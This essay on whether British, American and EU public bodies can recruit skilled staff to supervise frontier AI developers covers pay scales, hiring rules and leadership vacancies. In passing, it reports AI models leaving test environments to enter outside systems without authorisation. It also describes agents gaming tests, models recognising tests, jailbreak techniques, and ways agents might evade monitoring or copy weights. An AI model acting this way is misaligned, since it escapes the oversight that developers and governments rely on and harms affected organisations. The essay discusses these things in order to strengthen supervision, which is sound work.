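# Whether governments can staff technically competent supervisors of frontier AI developers

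## What government supervisors of frontier AI must be able to do

Britain, the United States and the European Union each run a public body that examines the most capable artificial intelligence models and the companies that build them, usually called frontier developers. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. A model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts through training. The trained model can write, code, answer questions and, when given tools, carry out long tasks by itself as an "agent". Engineers do not program these abilities directly, so neither the developer nor anyone else can find them by reading the code. They have to run experiments, and for that a public body needs researchers and engineers whom frontier developers are also trying to hire, at far higher pay than a ministry offers.

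A supervisor is a public body, or a person working for one, that examines a developer's models and risk management on the government's behalf, with or without legal powers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. A supervisor with technical depth, meaning the ability to find a fault that the developer has missed or kept to itself, could discover some problems without relying on such disclosures.

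### Testing, auditing and supervising

A tester takes a particular version of a model, sets it tasks or attacks it, and reports what happened. An auditor examines a company, checking whether the controls it describes on paper exist and work, and whether anyone fixes the problems those controls reveal. A supervisor follows one company for years, across many models. The supervisor keeps the test results and audit reports, asks what has changed since last time, and presses for corrections, or orders them if the law allows.

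The accord in Mascellino's title, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, provides for testing and a lot of auditing but no public supervisor. The companies agreed to run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and to have a separate internal team check that the controls operate. They also agreed to let an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work, and to have a board committee receive all the reports and make sure problems are fixed. President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, and according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance with the accord.

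A supervisor does not have to do all the testing itself, just as a bank regulator does not have to count a bank's cash. But it can safely rely on someone else's test only if it can tell whether the test is good, and most of the demand for technical staff in government comes from the need to judge tests.

### The work that needs technical staff

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network. Its staff have to build a simulated network, connect the model to the tools a hacker would use, decide how many attempts and how much computing time to allow, run the test, and read through the record of what the model did. A generalist official who receives the resulting score will tend to take it as a property of the model, when it is partly a property of the set-up. The same model may do much better with better tools or more time, so a low score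 can mean a weak model or a lazy test. A high score has its own trap, since a model can pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, for instance by finding a file that contains the answer. (The US testing centre's research blog, featured on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has a post on cheating by agents.)

Test scores are also subject to sampling error. A model that solves 30 of 50 tasks scores 60 per cent. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of those the tester might have chosen, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 46 to 74. A successor that solves 35 of the 50 scores ten points higher but may be no better. NIST, the US standards agency, argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyse such results. "Uplift"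 tests, which measure how much more people achieve with a model than without it, are harder still because they are experiments on people and need control groups and recruits with the right skills. NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to these tests until February 2027.

Attacking safeguards calls for a different temperament. Safeguards are the measures meant to stop people misusing a model: training that makes it refuse, separate programs that screen questions and answers, and checks on accounts. Someone without machine-learning experience will ask for something dangerous in a few dozen ways, get a refusal every time, and report that the safeguards hold. An experienced attacker writes software that generates thousands of variants, splits a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces, and searches for a single wording that gets every question answered. A trick that works 2 per cent of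 the time has about an 87 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A refusal rate of 98 per cent therefore means little until the official knows how many tries an attacker gets and whether the company would notice the failed ones.

Developers also write safety arguments to show that a model is fit to release. These usually claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, that safeguards would stop people getting it to, or that it would not misbehave unprompted and monitoring would catch it if it did. A good lawyer can check whether the conclusion follows and whether the company kept to its own procedures, but will probably miss a premise that fails for technical reasons. For example, a developer may cite the absence of sabotage attempts in tests, but this is weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested, as recent models sometimes can.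 Finding no bad plan in the model's written reasoning is also weaker evidence if that reasoning leaves out part of what drives its behaviour. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in how the UK handles AI.

Checking a developer's internal monitoring may be the hardest of these jobs to do from outside. Developers let AI agents work inside the company and use monitoring systems, some of them AI models themselves, to watch what the agents do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity), sets out ten voluntary practices for this. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed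 and that compromise the limits its operator imposed. It advises companies to track near-misses as well, and to map every channel through which an agent might copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. It also advises them to design security expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and to validate the monitors themselves.

An inspector needs enough experience to question a dashboard showing that a monitor catches 99 per cent of bad behaviour. They should ask how the company measured that figure, because planted examples are often easier to spot than real ones, and how much activity bypasses the monitor. They should also ask how staff handle false alarms. If ten of a million agent sessions in a day are harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, staff face about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones, and safety depends on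 how they deal with them.

Finally, someone must decide whether a test result should change a release. This requires technical judgement, often made quickly, about whether the developer has altered the model since the test, whether an extra filter would fix the problem or it lies in the model itself, and whether a modest result today suggests that the next version will cross a risk threshold. A non-specialist can overreact to a vivid transcript that took hours of expert coaching to produce, or dismiss a 5 per cent success rate on a task where every earlier model scored zero. Engineering expertise cannot settle how much risk the public should bear. The Commons committee treats the definition of harms and acceptable risks as a separate gap, and the power to stop a developer as another.

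### The three public bodies

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release and advises ministers. Government departments have since been reorganised. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade is listed with the Cabinet Office as a publisher of the AI minister's October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The same day, the Cabinet Office led the institute and others in issuing *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) rate the institute highly but point out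 that it cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. They also think its early access has been under threat. Ministers seem to want stronger powers, and in October 2026 they proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems wherever they are.

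Its American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to a wiki entry, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025). In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", an order that the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has formally remained inside NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House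 office. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, chiefly in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Other parts of government handle the classified work. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that this should not be read as a licensing requirement. Officials finalised the voluntary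 framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. CAISSI can test models without anyone's permission if their weights are free to download, and it has assessed two such Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

The AI Office is the only one of the three with legal enforcement powers. The European Commission created it within its own administration in early 2024, and it enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Commission, *European AI Office*). According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), it can demand documents from developers (Article 91). If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary, and may appoint independent experts for this (Article 92). It can then require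 a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, though developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin, says the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserve its formal powers for concerns that these don't resolve. This preference makes staff expertise more important, because the value of a dialogue with a developer's engineers depends largely on whether officials know what to ask. Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced for its mandate.

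### Private auditors

Organisations outside government also do this work. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research, which started in London, specialises in tests for deception, such as whether a model will hide what it is doing from the people in charge of it. Both have tested models before release at developers' invitation.

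MITRE is a private non-profit that runs research centres for the US government under long-term contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes it, along with similar centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as an outside assessor for the NSA's classified process. The paper argues that one agency now both sets and applies the standard, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch its errors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Using them would add a step between developer and government, which would take time and resources. Having secure facilities also does not mean they can attract people who know the newest models.

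### Skilled people and capable organisations

To supervise AI developers competently, a government needs skilled engineers, but also access to models, computing power, good software, authority and the freedom to report findings. An excellent researcher with no access to an unreleased model can only test what the public already has. With access but little computing power, the same researcher can run only a few short trials and gets the misleadingly low scores described above. UK AISI built a testing toolkit called Inspect and gives it away, which saves each new team from writing its own. Whether a finding leads to action depends on the supervisor's authority and its freedom to report. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, ABC News reports, so a fault that its staff find may now be known only to the government and the developer.

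The three bodies differ widely in which of these resources they have. UK AISI has experienced technical staff, computing power and early access, but it cannot order a developer to do anything. The AI Office can order developers to do a great deal but has few people able to judge what to order. CAISI is close to the agencies that hold classified knowledge of cyberattacks and weapons, but it has no permanent head and no power to compel developers. More of one resource can only partly make up for a lack of another, and money alone cannot supply a missing legal power. Technical skill is the only one of these resources that a legislature cannot create by passing a law.

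The question is whether governments can hire and keep enough technically skilled staff while competing for them with the companies they supervise. Governments may not need to match private auditors person for person. A public team can hold security clearances, which let it test a model against threats that an outside group may never learn about. It can also, in principle, stay in place for years and compare different developers' models. If government teams turn out to be less skilled than private auditors, the case for them depends on whether their staff actually hold clearances and stay for years, and whether those advantages make up for the difference in skill.

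## The pay gap between governments and AI companies

None of the three public bodies can freely set the salary it offers a good engineer. Each belongs to a larger civil service whose pay scale also has to suit lawyers, economists and administrators, and the three differ in how far above that scale they can pay.

### How each government sets pay

UK AISI has the most flexible arrangement. A specialist's civil service grade sets the base pay, and the institute adds a technical allowance. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 advert for researchers who attack models' safeguards, gives the rates for five levels. The last column below adds the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97 per cent of base pay.

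| Level | Base pay | Technical allowance | Salary | Salary plus pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £76,500–£86,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £98,700–£108,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £122,900–£132,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £146,600–£156,600 |
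| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £166,600 |

The allowance makes up between 39 and 50 per cent of the salary, so without it the institute would offer its most senior researchers about £75,000. AISI's *Careers* describes the allowance as ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, but the pension contribution is calculated on base salary alone. At Level 7 the contribution is £21,613 (0.2897 × £74,605), whereas on the full £145,000 it would be about £42,000. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so a promotion from one to the other does not increase the contribution.

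Most white-collar federal employees in the United States are paid on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists a top salary in Washington of $197,200, up from $195,200 in 2025. This is a legal cap tied to the pay of certain senior officials. An employee in the highest grade, GS-15, reaches it at the sixth step, so the last four steps bring no raise. The steps below the cap are about $5,640 apart, so without the cap the scale would reach roughly $220,000.

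NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, has its own pay system, with broad bands instead of grades. Managers have more freedom to set pay within a band, but the ceiling for an ordinary specialist is no higher. NIST (2026) lists salaries for scientists and engineers of $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V. A CAISI (as the centre was then called) advert for technical staff covers these two bands. Some people who work on AI at NIST earn much less. SURA's *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*, an advert for a post at the agency through an outside research programme, offers $80,000 to $150,000.

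A few federal employees can earn more than the GS-15 cap. The pay range for senior executives is $151,661 to $228,000 (Federal Register, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the centre will have to pay senior researchers and team leads above the cap to compete with industry. It suggests using NIST's special authority for senior scientific posts, or excepted appointments, which bypass the normal rules of open competition.

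A cap on total pay limits how much bonuses can help. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, agencies can add bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval. But salary and bonuses together cannot normally exceed the top rate for senior officials, which was $250,600 in 2025 and rose 1 per cent to about $253,100 in 2026. An engineer on $197,200 with a 25 per cent bonus would receive $246,500, close to the limit. OPM can let agencies exceed the limit for "critical" positions, and the institute suggests that it do so for some AI roles.

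The AI Office seems to have the least room of the three to compete on pay. EU institutions share one pay scale, and András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer for its 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the scale's rigidity leaves little scope to attract people from the private sector. The article found recent postings at between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they look. But even if a new hire paid no tax and a private-sector employee paid 40 per cent, $120,000 at the AI Office would be worth no more than $200,000 at a company.

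The best-paid ordinary specialists in all three places earn about the same. At $1.35 to the pound, the rate Transformer used, UK AISI's £145,000 is about $196,000, within 1 per cent of the American cap. The AI Office reaches that level only at the top of its advertised pay and under an unrealistic assumption about tax. These are good salaries by most standards. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's pay would count as good in almost any other sector.

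### What frontier developers pay

Anthropic had to disclose its staff costs when it applied to go public. It had 5,300 employees, and its staff costs were just over $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news item that relays Business Insider's reporting. This total covers wages, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and share awards. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that this comes to $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year.

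Most of that is equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) puts stock-based compensation at $1.07 billion for the quarter, or about $808,000 per employee over a year. The other $630 million or so comes to about $475,000 per employee, but that includes benefits and payroll taxes, so the average salary and bonus must be lower.

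UK AISI's Level 7 package of £166,600 is worth about $225,000. Anthropic's average cost per employee is 5.7 times as high with equity and 2.1 times as high without it. The comparison is rough. Anthropic's costs include payroll taxes, which the UK figure leaves out, and this exaggerates the gap a little. But Anthropic's average also includes salespeople and administrators, and a researcher senior enough for Level 7 would probably earn more than the average. The equity cost is also an accounting estimate, usually based on what shares were worth when the company granted them, so someone who joined early may hold shares worth far more than the accounts suggest.

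An average also doesn't show how unequal pay is. The America First Policy Institute cites a median above $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, from the pay-data website Levels.fyi. That is about two and a half times the American cap, and a better guide than Anthropic's average to what a good but not famous engineer would give up to work for the government.

Meta has reportedly offered packages of up to $1.5 billion, according to the institute's brief. No government could match that, but very few of the people a government needs will ever get such an offer. Large packages also don't guarantee that people will stay. Kabir mentions a Meta recruit who left after a year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

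A government probably could not win a bidding war for ordinary engineers, because the companies can easily afford to go higher. Anthropic's staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023, but 杨 reports that they were only 15 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If UK AISI raised its top salary by half, to £217,500, Anthropic could outbid it again, and the extra cost would barely show in its accounts.

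### Competing with private auditors

Private auditors are not bound by civil service pay scales, but they have less money than AI developers. METR is a non-profit, so it cannot offer shares. Like a government, it has to attract people with salaries and interesting work, and it is looking for much the same people.

An engineer who leaves a frontier developer to spend a few years testing models in the public interest gives up future share awards whether she joins METR or CAISSI. Salary therefore matters more when she chooses between those two than when she compares either with a developer. CAISSI has an office in San Francisco, across the bay from METR's base in Berkeley. If METR offers her more than $197,200, CAISSI cannot match it in ordinary salary. In London, where Apollo Research started, the equivalent limit is £145,000. Auditors have good reason to offer more than these amounts, because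 the engineers they want could earn $500,000 at an AI company.

A legislature could realistically close this gap. If CAISI needed an extra $100,000 a year for each of 50 specialists to keep up with what private auditors pay, the cost would be $5 million a year. That is a tiny sum for a national government, but it is half of the $10 million that Congress appropriated for the centre in fiscal 2026.

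### Why people accept lower pay

Economists call the pay that someone gives up for a more attractive job a compensating differential. A person who cares about both money and the work will choose the public job if

B(public) − B(company) ≥ W(company) − W(public),

where W is yearly pay and B is what the rest of the job is worth to that person in money. For our Level 7 researcher, the right-hand side is about $250,000 if we leave out equity, using Anthropic's average, and more than $1 million if we include it.

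Very few people would value the advantages of public service enough to accept this pay cut, but a government needs only a few. If one in fifty of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would accept it, that would be 106 people, while UK AISI had only about 90 technical staff in August 2025. Many of the 106 would not be engineers, but governments can also recruit from other AI companies. A government could therefore build a capable team despite a pay gap that would deter almost everyone, as long as those willing to accept it include enough of the right people.

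The institute aims its adverts at those few. It advertises access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, chances to publish, and freedom to do research that need not lead to a product. It also mentions direct lines to the Prime Minister's office, which no developer or auditor can offer in the same way.

There is evidence that scientists will accept lower pay in exchange for some of these things. A 2004 study by the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that each biologist had received and found that employers who let them publish tended to offer lower salaries. Comparing offers to the same person matters because more talented scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which hides the trade-off in comparisons between people. The finding may not apply to AI engineers, who may differ from biologists and may have to turn down a million dollars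 a year, which no one in Stern's study did.

Recent hires also suggest that governments can recruit from AI companies despite the pay gap. By 2025 UK AISI had hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and the AI Office's safety unit had hired Simon Möller from Google, all at public salaries. The US Tech Force, a federal scheme for technologists on one- or two-year terms, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for cohorts of 1,000. I would not give that number much weight without the hires, because expressing interest takes almost no effort and many of those people may lack the skills to test a frontier model.

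CAISSI has less to offer besides pay. It can promise early access to models and a part in national security work, but it has stopped publishing its research, so it loses the attraction that Stern measured. Higher pay would not bring it more staff for now, because none of its six teams were hiring at the end of September 2026, according to its careers page.

The weak point in the argument that non-financial rewards can offset lower government pay is that companies often offer large non-financial rewards too. An engineer who wants to make AI safe can try to do so inside a developer, with more computing power and with models that outsiders will not see for months. Some developers recruit on this basis. A government has to persuade such people that they can pursue the same aim better as public employees, which depends on whether anyone acts on what its staff find. Private auditors also offer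 a mission and a chance to publish, so a government's advantages over them are mostly influence and access to classified information.

### Where lower pay does more damage

The pay gap widens with experience, so senior people give up more pay by working for a government. UK AISI's top salary is 2.2 times its lowest, whereas pay at the developers can rise from a few hundred thousand dollars into the millions. The AI Office's recruitment fits this pattern. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, but Transformer reported that in autumn 2025 it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities may partly explain these vacancies. Governments may also struggle to keep the leaders they do hire. The two researchers who recommend UK AISI on its careers page, Irving and Yarin Gal, are now listed there as its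 former chief scientist and former research director.

Equity also makes the timing of a move matter. Company shares usually vest, or are handed over, in stages, and an employee who leaves loses whatever has not yet vested. A researcher whose $3.2 million grant vests evenly over four years receives $800,000 a year, about Anthropic's average. If she leaves after one year, she forfeits $2.4 million, more than twelve years' salary at UK AISI's highest level. She will probably not join the government that year, though she may well do so later.

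Vested shares cause a different problem, because an official who owns part of a company cannot credibly examine it. The America First Policy Institute says that AI experts hesitate to join the US government partly because they would have to sell most of their equity in technology companies. According to its job advert, CAISI requires new staff to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days and again every year.

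A stock-market listing could help governments recruit some people from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* points out that going public could let some employees sell shares they have earned. Those who become rich this way can afford to work for a public salary, and once they have sold, their conflict of interest largely goes away. But a listing also makes it harder to recruit colleagues with unvested shares, because they can see what those shares would be worth at the current market price.

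The pay gap also makes it harder to recruit people with families in expensive cities. A 26-year-old who shares a flat may hardly notice the difference between $197,200 and $500,000, but someone with two children and a mortgage in San Francisco will. Federal pay includes a local supplement, which FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) puts at 46.34 per cent of base pay in the San Francisco area and 33.94 per cent in Washington. But General Schedule pay is capped at the same dollar amount in both cities. A GS-15 employee reaches the cap at the third step in San Francisco and the sixth in Washington, so employees at the top of the grade earn the same in both.

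CAISI also expects its employees to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, though it allows other arrangements for some forms of engagement. UK AISI allows hybrid working and, where the job permits, lets staff work from offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford, where a salary of £105,000 buys much more than in central London.

The pay gap affects who joins as well as how many. At present salaries, a public team will tend to attract people who are early in their careers, already have money, or have unusually strong convictions. They may be excellent, but the team is likely to lack mid-career engineers who have spent ten years building large models, and some faults in a developer's safety case are hard to spot without that experience.

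### How US financial regulators left the federal pay scale

The American government has faced a similar problem with bank examiners, who need skills that banks pay well for. In 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan institutions had collapsed, Congress exempted the main federal banking regulators from the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. The regulators could then set their own pay, but the law required them to seek to keep it comparable across agencies, which limited their incentive to poach each other's staff.

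Congress gave banking regulators freedom over pay but at first left out the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock market. The SEC's lawyers and accountants stayed on the ordinary federal pay scale, while banking regulators paid more for similar skills and Wall Street paid more still. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. Congress gave the SEC similar freedom over pay in 2002, and turnover fell over the following years.

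It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to pay. The crash in technology shares that began in 2000 had already weakened private demand for securities lawyers, so some people would have stayed anyway. Still, the episode suggests that a regulator can benefit from raising salaries even when they remain far below private pay. The SEC's new salaries were closer to those at the banking regulators, but a successful Wall Street lawyer still earned several times as much.

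The equivalent step for AI would be to match the pay at private auditors and other public bodies, without trying to match the developers' pay. Public bodies already lose staff to one another. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. The analogy is limited because financial lawyers receive much of their pay in cash and do not usually give up several million dollars in shares when they move to the SEC.

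Lifting the pay cap would also help little if CAISI's budget stayed the same, because the centre could then raise pay only by employing fewer people. Its budget depends on an annual vote in Congress, unlike those of several banking regulators, which collect fees or insurance premiums from the banks they oversee.

The America First Policy Institute proposes a narrower exemption than the one financial regulators have. It would let an agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" at pay outside the normal range, as the Pentagon can already do with a limited number of specialists. At an agency the size of CAISSI, 20 posts would probably cover the team leads and senior researchers, who are the hardest to attract on current terms. The engineers under them would still face the ordinary pay cap, and METR could still outbid the government for each of them.

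## How the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office hire

UK AISI and the AI Office compete for some of the same people, and staff have moved in both directions. Friederike Grosse-Holz, for example, left UK AISI for the AI Office's safety unit, according to Transformer. In August 2025 UK AISI had about 250 staff. A few weeks later the AI Office had about half as many, even though it, unlike UK AISI, had a law to enforce.

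Pay accounts for some of this difference, but the two bodies also recruit under different rules. UK AISI can hire specialists without the usual open competition and can fill many technical posts with people from almost any country. The AI Office hires EU citizens, and its procedure takes months.

### The British exception to open competition

The British civil service must normally appoint people on merit after "fair and open competition". A department advertises the post, judges all applicants against the same criteria and appoints the best one. The principle goes back to Victorian reformers who wanted to stop ministers giving jobs to their friends, and the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 made it law. An independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces it.

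Section 12 of the Act lets the regulator exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it or the post belongs to a government employment scheme. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how UK AISI came to rely on this section. In 2024 the technology department argued that it had to build the institute's team quickly to meet an urgent goal and could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. The candidates were also used to much faster hiring, in which people normally start work a week after applying.

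The regulator and the institute then piloted "class approvals". The regulator agrees in advance to a type of role and a way of filling it, and the institute can hire a small number of people within those limits. The conditions include technical and behavioural interviews. The institute regularly reports its appointments, and the regulator checks that it has kept to the conditions. The pilot went well enough that the regulator expanded it, raised the number of exceptions the department may make, and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

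The interviews take the place of open competition, so their quality matters a lot. AISI says on its careers page that technical applicants typically send a CV and a short written statement, then do a technical interview and a take-home coding test. They also have two to four further interviews, including one with a senior team member. Applicants for non-technical posts do not have to answer in the "STAR" format (situation, task, action, result), which civil service interviewers often expect and which can put capable people who have never worked in government at a disadvantage.

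Even if a coding test shows that a candidate is good enough, someone better might have applied to an open competition. UK AISI does advertise, but AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other, so hiring by exception could favour those who are already well connected. The regulator publishes the exceptions it approves only at Pay Band 2 and above, which means directors and their superiors. Most engineers rank well below that, so outsiders have little chance to check how they were hired. That is a real drawback for a body that examines companies where some of its staff used to work.

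The regulator does not give UK AISI's actual hiring times, so it is also unclear how close the institute has come to the one-week norm. Several interviews and a take-home test would be hard to fit into a week. The institute probably still hires more slowly than an AI company, though much faster than most of government.

Section 12 deals only with competition, so the institute's openness to foreigners is a separate matter. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, but for many technical posts it can hire people of nearly all nationalities, subject to security vetting. This may help it more than hiring speed does, because AI researchers in London come from all over the world and a British-only rule would exclude many of them.

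### A hundred technical staff and a shortage of leaders

UK AISI started from almost nothing in 2023 and had about 90 technical staff by August 2025. The *Cognitive Revolution* podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* put the number at roughly 100 in early 2026. The institute's *About* page now gives it as "100+", but the page still names Irving as chief scientist, so it may predate his departure. Growth has clearly slowed, since the institute added about 90 technical staff in its first two years and perhaps 10 or 20 in the year after that.

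The total cost of salaries probably doesn't limit UK AISI's hiring. Its budget is £66 million a year. If 100 technical staff all earned the top rate, £166,600 including pension contributions, they would cost about £17 million before payroll taxes, or a quarter of the budget. Another 20 would add £3.3 million. The budget also has to cover computing power, grants and other staff, but a government that wanted 20 more engineers could find the money.

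Irving's account suggests that the institute's biggest shortage is of leaders. In *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 essay about leaving for family reasons, he asks people at research-director level more than once to get in touch, and tells them he would love them to do his job. He does not call recruitment the institute's main constraint, and says that it already has many talented people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing from outside the institute, do treat its technical staff as scarce. They call these staff its "most critical asset" and advise it not to overload them with extra work such as funding research.

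On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board had eight listings. Only four were definite vacancies, which is not many for a technical team of more than 100. Two of those were for leaders, an engineering lead and the lead of a research team on the risks of AI agents. The other two were for a senior software engineer and a researcher who would try to break models' alignment. The remaining four listings, including one for a research director, were expressions of interest, which let a team collect names without promising a job.

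By late November the careers page showed a vacancy for a private secretary and no technical posts, but the page needs JavaScript to work properly, so the technical list may have failed to load. A halt in UK AISI's hiring of engineers within weeks of advertising for them would also fit poorly with Irving's appeal. The October board is better evidence, and it suggests that the institute was still hiring selectively, mostly for senior or specialised roles.

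### How the AI Office recruits

The AI Office hires its technology specialists mainly as contract agents, a category of EU employee outside the permanent civil service. A contract agent in a Commission department can stay for six years at most. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, says open-ended contracts are possible only in certain places, such as EU agencies and the Commission's offices abroad. The posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) started with one-year contracts, which the Commission could extend up to the six-year limit.

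The Commission fills some more senior jobs with temporary agents, who are on the same grades as permanent officials. One example is the team leader post in the AI Office's compliance unit, described in the European Commission's *Team Leader Technical Requirements, Conformity Assessment and Regulated Products* (2025).

When the EU AI Office first recruited technology specialists, in March 2024, applicants had to register in an EU recruitment database, pass multiple-choice tests and then attend an interview, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. The EU's standard tests for contract agents measure verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. They are a fair way to compare thousands of applicants for ordinary office jobs, but they are a poor guide to whether someone can find a weakness in a model's safeguards, and UK AISI's coding test is closer to that work.

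The AI Office's whole hiring process takes several months. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some applicants had taken other jobs while they waited. This is the most direct evidence that slow hiring drives away people whom the office's salaries had not put off, since they knew the pay when they applied. However, Uuk gave no number, and some of these applicants may have used the other offer as an excuse to turn down low pay.

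Only EU citizens can normally apply to the EU AI Office. This excludes the Americans, Canadians, Indians and Chinese who make up much of the field and, since Brexit, most British researchers. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is "very small". Europeans with the most sought-after skills often move to the United States for higher pay or choose an AI hub such as London or Paris over Brussels.

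Within this pool, the Commission also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, the staffing consultant, thought in 2025 that this reflected an unspoken political wish rather than a hard rule. The Commission's 2026 notice for legal officers refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so the balancing now has at least some written basis. The list need not work as a quota, but the Commission has a reason to prefer an engineer from an underrepresented country over an equally good one from elsewhere. If the balance of the whole team matters, it may also have a reason to wait for other candidates.

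The AI Office has been slowest to fill its senior posts. In November 2024 it was advertising for a lead scientific adviser to direct its testing of general-purpose models, with applications closing on 13 December, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). The post was still vacant in autumn 2025. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser as the office's powers were about to take effect in August 2026. If this is the same post under a slightly different title, as it appears to be, it was vacant for most of the time the office was preparing to enforce the law.

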